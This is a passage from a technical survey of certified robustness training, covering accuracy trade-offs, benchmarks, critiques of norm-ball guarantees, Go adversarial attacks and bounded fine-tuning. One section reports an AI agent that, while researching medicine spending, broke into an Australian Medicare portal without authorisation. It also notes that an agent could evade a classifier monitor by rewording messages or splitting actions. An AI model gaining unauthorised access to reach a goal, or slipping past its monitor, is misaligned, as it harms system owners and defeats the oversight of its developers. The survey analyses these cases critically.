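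At 8/255, the student's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below the teacher's, but its accuracy under attack is only 5.3 points lower. The teacher classifies 31.6% of images correctly only when they are not attacked, compared with 17.0% for the student. The correct answers lost through certified training seem to be mainly ones that an attacker could have flipped anyway, but they are still a loss if nobody attacks the system.

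Larger networks lose less clean accuracy when trained adversarially. Bunzel compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the robust networks had 7.6 points less clean accuracy on average. But the ten most robust networks averaged 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98 networks at this radius. Robustness and clean accuracy have risen together with better training and more data.

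### Capacity, regularisation and inactive neurons

CNN7 can represent a more accurate and robust classifier than the student, because the teacher has the same layers and reaches 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% under attack. But a verifier can't prove those results. A more plausible version of the capacity explanation is that only a small part of CNN7's possible weight settings gives tight bounds, and that this part contains few accurate classifiers.

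MNIST at radius 0.1 fits this explanation. MTL-IBP loses only 0.3 points of clean accuracy relative to ordinary training, and TAPS certifies 98.52% of images, close to the EDAC network's 98.95% accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the networks having enough capacity for the task, though digits may also just be easy to tell apart.

If tight bounds use up capacity, less regularisation should improve certified accuracy, and at small radii it does. Mao and colleagues compared certified accuracy with propagation tightness, which is 1 when IBP loses no precision. On MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy rose consistently as tightness fell, and the best networks had a tightness close to zero. At the larger radii, 0.3 and 8/255, all the networks had much tighter bounds, and the relationship was unclear. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably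 in certified accuracy.

The likely reason is that branch-and-bound can make up for loose bounds only at small radii. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, because it comes from a few methods that also differ in other ways. For example, the methods with the loosest bounds also train on attacks.

Inactive neurons explain less of the accuracy gap, since TAPS and MTL-IBP outperformed IBP on MNIST at radius 0.1 despite deactivating more neurons. But on CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks kept more neurons active at the larger radius than at the smaller one, while certified networks did not. Mao and colleagues suspect that the warm-up phase causes this difference, because a neuron that training deactivates early is hard to reactivate.

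### Difficult optimisation and difficult images

Baader and colleagues proved that networks with nearly exact interval bounds exist for every continuous function, although these networks may be enormous. Distillation gives more practical evidence that training misses good solutions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's robust teacher improved CNN7 without changing its architecture, so better certifiable weights already existed. At 8/255, the teacher hardly changed certified accuracy, either because those networks are closer to the limit for their size or because the teacher's features are hard to reproduce with tight bounds.

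Some of the remaining failures depend on the image more than on the method. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certified training methods succeeded on each of the 10,000 MNIST test images. They compared the counts with those expected if the networks failed independently.

| ℓ∞ radius | Certified by none: observed / expected | Certified by all six: observed / expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 / 0 | 9,743 / 9,062 |
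| 0.3 | 452 / 0 | 9,180 / 6,816 |

At radius 0.3, the networks fail to certify an average of about 619 images each. Nearly three quarters of these, 452 images, are failures shared by all six methods. Better verification would certify few of them, because each network had at most 78 images that it classified correctly under attack but that were not certified. Each network therefore misclassifies at least 374 of the 452 shared failures, either unaltered or under attack.

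Adversarial training doesn't avoid these failures either, since the EDAC network misclassified about 500 images under attack at this radius. Mao and colleagues found the same pattern on other datasets and architectures and suggested ordering the training images by difficulty. That might help with optimisation, but not with images that lie close to another class.

### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

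Three theoretical papers address whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that it can be. In their data, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with probability p, and many weak features each follow a normal distribution with mean η times the label and variance 1.

Suppose p is 0.95, η is 0.1 and there are 900 weak features. Each weak feature reveals almost nothing, but their average predicts the label with 99.9% accuracy. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.2 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.1 to −0.1, so that they look as if they came from the other class. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy then does very badly:

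1. The strong feature is wrong for 5% of unaltered inputs. With only 1% of errors to spare, the classifier can follow the strong feature on at most a fifth of these.
2. After the attack, the weak features point to the wrong class on every input, while the strong feature is still right for 95%. To the classifier, these inputs look just like the ones in step 1.
3. It therefore follows the strong feature on at most a fifth of them, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. (In the other 5%, both kinds of feature mislead. Getting those right would use up the permitted errors for a smaller gain.)

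In general, a classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. The bound holds for every classifier, even with unlimited data, so scale can't remove this trade-off. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same mechanism more generally, saying that a robust classifier can rely only on features that remain predictive after the permitted changes.

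The theorem depends on data in which a permitted change can make one class look like the other. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, showed that the trade-off disappears if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and define the score

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative input − distance to the nearest positive input) / 2r

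At a positive input, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so the score is at least 1. Moving the input by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so the score changes by at most 1/r per unit and stays positive for every change smaller than r. The same argument works for negative inputs, so this classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r.

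They also measured the separation in real datasets and found that the closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels is about 0.21 (54/255) apart in ℓ∞. Robustness at radius 8/255 requires a separation of only 16/255.

This makes it unlikely that overlapping classes explain much of the gap on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't prove that a network can learn the ideal classifier. That classifier's score uses the distance to every possible image of each class, and training supplies only 50,000 images. A larger sample would also contain closer pairs. The invalid images found by Bartoldson and colleagues don't contradict the measurement, because attacked images aren't part of the dataset. They do show that a change much smaller than the pixel distance between images can alter what people see.

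*Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for two classes, limiting the Lipschitz constant does not by itself reduce accuracy. The distance to a decision boundary, counted as negative on one side, is a 1-Lipschitz function with exactly that boundary, however intricate the boundary is. More simply, any network with a finite Lipschitz constant can be made 1-Lipschitz by dividing its scores by that constant, which leaves its predictions unchanged.

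Dividing an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same accuracy, but it also shrinks the margins, so the certificates may be tiny. The loss function determines how training balances accuracy against certificate size. If cross-entropy divides the scores by a large temperature T, the loss is almost linear in the lead of the correct class. Raising the lead by 0.1 on nine images then lowers the total loss even if the lead falls by 0.8 on a tenth image and it becomes misclassified. A small T prevents this by concentrating training on the misclassified images.

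The result concerns what 1-Lipschitz functions can represent. A network of limited size can only approximate the distance function, and training may not find a good approximation. The LipNeXt results still agree with the theory. Trained with generated images, the largest CIFAR-10 network reached 92.7% clean accuracy, higher than any ordinary CNN7 in the table above.

The theory does not rule out CIFAR-10 classifiers far better than today's certified networks. Tsipras and colleagues' example shows that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness can be unavoidable on artificial data, but nobody has shown that the same is true of photographs at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Limited data, shallow networks and the demand for tight bounds better explain the present loss of accuracy.

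### When certified training improves empirical robustness

Certified training sometimes produces networks that resist attacks better than adversarial training does. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) compares it with adversarial training based on one-step attacks. This form of adversarial training is fast but can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack and suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones.

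They added interval bounds to N-FGSM, a one-step attack that starts from a noisy image. One version used the Exp-IBP loss. The other used ForwAbs, a penalty that applies IBP's rule for linear layers but leaves out the narrowing effect of the ReLUs. The resulting width is at least as large as IBP's, but it takes one pass through the network to compute instead of two. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for CNN7 after 160 epochs. PGD-5 and PGD-10 are adversarial training with five and ten attack steps.

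| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 0.02% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 4.31% |
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 3.25% |
| PGD-5 | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 5.52% |
| PGD-10 | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 6.15% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 3.78% |

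Both additions keep N-FGSM from collapsing at the larger radii. Surprisingly, plain IBP training, which uses no attacks, does best on CIFAR-10 at 24/255. It also leads at 16/255, but by less than the reported uncertainty.

This result holds only under narrow conditions. IBP is almost 11 points behind PGD-10 at 8/255, and it also loses on CIFAR-100. At 24/255, its accuracy is 16.73%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. The result also depends on the shallow network and long training schedule. On a deeper 18-layer network trained for 30 epochs, the interval bounds explode at the start, so De Palma and colleagues could not use plain IBP. Exp-IBP still prevented the collapse there, but settings chosen for 24/255 considerably reduced robustness at 12/255.

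The interval term also has a different effect at each radius. At 8/255, IBP certified no images for the best Exp-IBP network, so the term only made the network smoother. At 24/255, IBP certified 14.74% of images, almost all of those still classified correctly under attack.

Comparisons on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depend heavily on the training recipe. In CTBENCH, plain IBP kept 35.48% accuracy under attack, 6 points more than here and within half a point of PGD training. SABR reached 36.11% against PGD's 35.93%, and on MNIST at radius 0.3, TAPS reached 94.66% against PGD's 93.83%. EDAC beat all the certified methods in both settings, by more than 6 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.4 on MNIST.

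## What norm-ball guarantees offer the safety of advanced AI

A deployed system can compute a certificate for each new input, but the certificate proves only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for everything, which is useless even though it has a certificate for every input.

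Norm distance is also a poor measure of whether an image's meaning has changed. Shifting a photograph by one pixel usually takes it outside the ball without changing what it shows, while Bartoldson and colleagues found that some changes within a radius of 8/255 alter what people see.

### Attackers who can leave the ball

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, asked which real attackers would have to keep their changes to an input within a small norm ball, and sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

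| What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A change that nobody could notice | None found |
| Any change that preserves the content | A pirated boxing broadcast, cropped to evade a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that delivers a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

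The norm ball comes closest to the first row, for which they could not find a convincing product or system. The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. But an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Signs also blow over in the wind, so cars already have to cope with missing ones.

They also described the "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the network misclassifies the input. Defences that lower accuracy on unaltered inputs make this attack succeed more often. On CIFAR-10, CNN7 misclassifies 8.7% of unaltered images after ordinary training and 46.3% after AD-CERT training at radius 8/255, so the attack would work about five times as often on the certified network.

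Gilmer and colleagues tested whether robustness carries over to other changes, using the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at ℓ∞ radius 0.3, which nobody had broken within that radius. When an attacker could change only background pixels, which left the digit clearly legible, accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a randomly oriented line across the image. It required no knowledge of the network and typically took six tries to cause an error.

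Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of it. In his view, the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and the right balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on how often attackers are present. The CIFAR-10 results allow a rough estimate of how often attackers must be present for certified training to improve overall accuracy. If attacks always defeat the ordinary CNN7, and the AD-CERT network keeps exactly its certified accuracy on attacked inputs, the AD-CERT network gives more correct answers overall when attackers supply more than about 16% of the inputs at radius 2/255, or 51% at 8/255.

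However, the same calculation favours adversarial training over certified training. At 2/255, an adversarially trained CNN7 has higher clean accuracy than the AD-CERT network, and its accuracy under attack is higher than AD-CERT's certified accuracy. Certified training makes sense mainly for someone who needs a figure that no stronger attack can lower. Gilmer and colleagues themselves noted that later attacks had shown 18 published defences to be weaker than reported, and a valid certificate rules this out for the threat model it covers. Researchers have since extended certificates to patches and rotations, which are closer to the changes that an attacker or a badly mounted camera might cause.

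### Certificates for attacked inputs

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", mainly because an image can be certified even after an attacker has altered it.

Suppose a classifier places images on a line and labels them "dog" below 0 and "cat" above it. A picture of a dog is at −0.1, so its certified radius is 0.1. If an attacker moves it to 0.4, the classifier labels it "cat" with a certified radius of 0.4, which is larger than the radius for the correct label.

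This argument has a limit, which Cullen and colleagues partly acknowledge. If the attacker can move an image by at most ε, and the system accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least ε, the attack cannot change an accepted answer. The original image lies within ε of the altered one, so the altered image's certificate covers it and both must have the same class. In the example, the attacker moved the image by 0.5, so a system designed for attacks of that size would have rejected the altered image. However, it would also have rejected the original, and a real attacker can move an image by more than ε.

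The paper makes several further criticisms:

- A certificate in one norm may give little protection in another, and usually none against rotations or shifts.
- A radius of 2 means little on its own, because other images may all lie within that distance, or none may.
- Published certificates can help attackers, who learn that they need not search inside the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues therefore want only trusted users to see them. Secrecy wouldn't stop an attacker who has the network's weights and can compute the certificates directly.
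- Most of the research concerns classifiers, and the AI systems that people rely on most in future may not be classifiers.

The paper also accepts in principle the objection that partial protection is better than none, but predicts that the word "guarantee" will make users neglect other safeguards. It supports this prediction with an analogy to differential privacy, where companies could use formal guarantees as advertising, and not with evidence from users of certified models. Clearly labelling the threat model would address much of the concern, though it would not extend what the guarantee covers.

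### Unseen corruptions

A certificate doesn't cover blur or a change in lighting, but certified training may still help with them. Mao and colleagues tested their CTBENCH networks on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 kinds of corruption that leave the digits recognisable. None of the networks were trained on these corruptions. They measured each network's accuracy on corrupted images divided by its accuracy on clean ones.

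Certified training generally did better than ordinary training, but its effect ranged from a large gain to a large loss depending on the corruption. It helped on images reduced to their edges, while adversarial training had the advantage on images with an added stripe. Both did worse than ordinary training on brightness changes. Certified training's losses mostly occurred where adversarial training didn't help either, which led Mao and colleagues to suggest that some corruptions conflict with adversarial robustness itself.

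Certified accuracy was also a poor guide to which networks handled corruptions better, so someone who wants resistance to fog or blur should test for it directly.

Mao and colleagues report consistent results on CIFAR-10, but the measure can make certified networks look better than they are on that dataset. A network whose accuracy falls from 50% on clean images to 45% on corrupted ones scores 0.90, while one that falls from 91% to 73% scores 0.80, although the second is far more accurate on the corrupted images. This matters little on MNIST, because all the networks have nearly the same clean accuracy.

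### A break-in without a perturbation

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicines. It tried different techniques to get the information and ended up with unauthorised access, though investigators found no evidence that it had reached personal data. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during internal training and evaluation.

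The government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach of a government portal* (2026) reports that the information taken has since become public.

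None of these accounts mentions a manipulated input. The task was ordinary, and the harm came from how the agent pursued it. A certificate needs an input at the centre of the ball and an output that should stay the same, but here that output was the break-in. A perfect proof of stability would have shown only that the agent would still break in if someone slightly altered its instructions.

Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI instead cut off live internet access in these research environments and now serves web pages from stored copies. The company also said that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff.

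Nobody designed certified training to control an agent's goals. Robustness may still matter for the agent's monitor, if the monitor is a classifier that the agent or an outside attacker could learn to evade. But either could reword a message or split an action into harmless-looking steps. Neither is a small change as measured by a norm, so the monitor would need guarantees over a very different set of changes.

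### Whether capability brings robustness

If more capable systems became robust on their own, there would be less need for these methods. Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any human and train by playing against an opponent.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, a leading Go program. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing well by normal standards. It mainly won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. Human experts learned to beat KataGo in the same way without a computer's help.

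*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were again variants of the ring.

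Superhuman average performance therefore did not bring worst-case robustness, even with defences aimed at a known weakness. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who assumes that greater capability will bring robustness. It doesn't prove that greater capability never will, because the result concerns a single game and one persistent weakness, and the AI models of 2026 are far more general than these Go programs.

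The Go results support the search for worst-case guarantees more than they support the use of norm balls. The attacker won by playing legal moves over many turns to reach positions that KataGo misjudged. A proof that KataGo's evaluation is stable under tiny changes to the numbers that encode the board would not have ruled out any of those positions.

### Where the proofs match a real requirement

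Norm-ball guarantees are most useful where engineers can say in advance which changes will occur. Sensor noise and slight camera rotations affect vehicles and aircraft without any attacker, and engineers can measure how large these changes get. Yang and colleagues certified a steering network in this setting, and Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues hope to verify runway detectors in it. The objection about missing stop signs still applies, because a stable perception network can be wrong and the rest of the vehicle has to handle its errors.

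The case is better for small controllers. The proofs for simulated drones cover every starting state in a region and establish the property the engineer cares about, that the drone settles where it should. However, they apply only to the equations that model the drone, and the real machine may behave differently. Such a controller could work inside a larger system that nobody can verify as a whole.

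Some of the methods may also carry over to large models. Limiting a transformer's Lipschitz constant is possible, but the bounds have so far been astronomically large at competitive accuracy. A newer idea is to bound the effect of changing the weights instead of the input. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, apply it to fine-tuning, which can erode a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it to. Their method has three steps:

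1. Choose a measure of failure and a limit for its average. In the experiments, the measure is the error rate on an earlier task.
2. Search for the largest box of weights around the current ones for which computed bounds keep the average failure below the limit. (A zonotope can replace the box.)
3. Fine-tune the model in any way. If the new weights fall outside the box, move them to the nearest point inside it.

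For example, suppose a classifier computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with weights (2, −1), and the input (1, 1), which now scores 1, should have a positive score. If each weight may change by up to 0.4, the lowest possible score is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2, so every update within that box keeps the score for this input positive. If fine-tuning would change the weights to (2.2, −2.5), the score would be −0.3. Moving the second weight back to the edge of the box gives (2.2, −1.4) and a score of 0.8.

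The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it holds even if someone chose the data maliciously, provided the last step is enforced. If there are several earlier tasks, the weights have to stay in the region where all their boxes overlap. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues report that the method matches or beats heuristic ways of preventing forgetting on image benchmarks, hate-speech detection and adaptation to new languages.

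This suits AI developers better than a ball around an image does, because they decide which updates to install and can enforce the limit. But the model must already meet the requirement before the update, and a small box may leave little room to learn. The bounds also come from a finite sample, so the guarantee for new data from the same source holds only with high probability. Most importantly, someone has to turn the desired behaviour into a score on example data. Even if a developer proved that an update preserves a model's average refusal rate on a set of known harmful requests, the model might still comply with a request unlike any of them.
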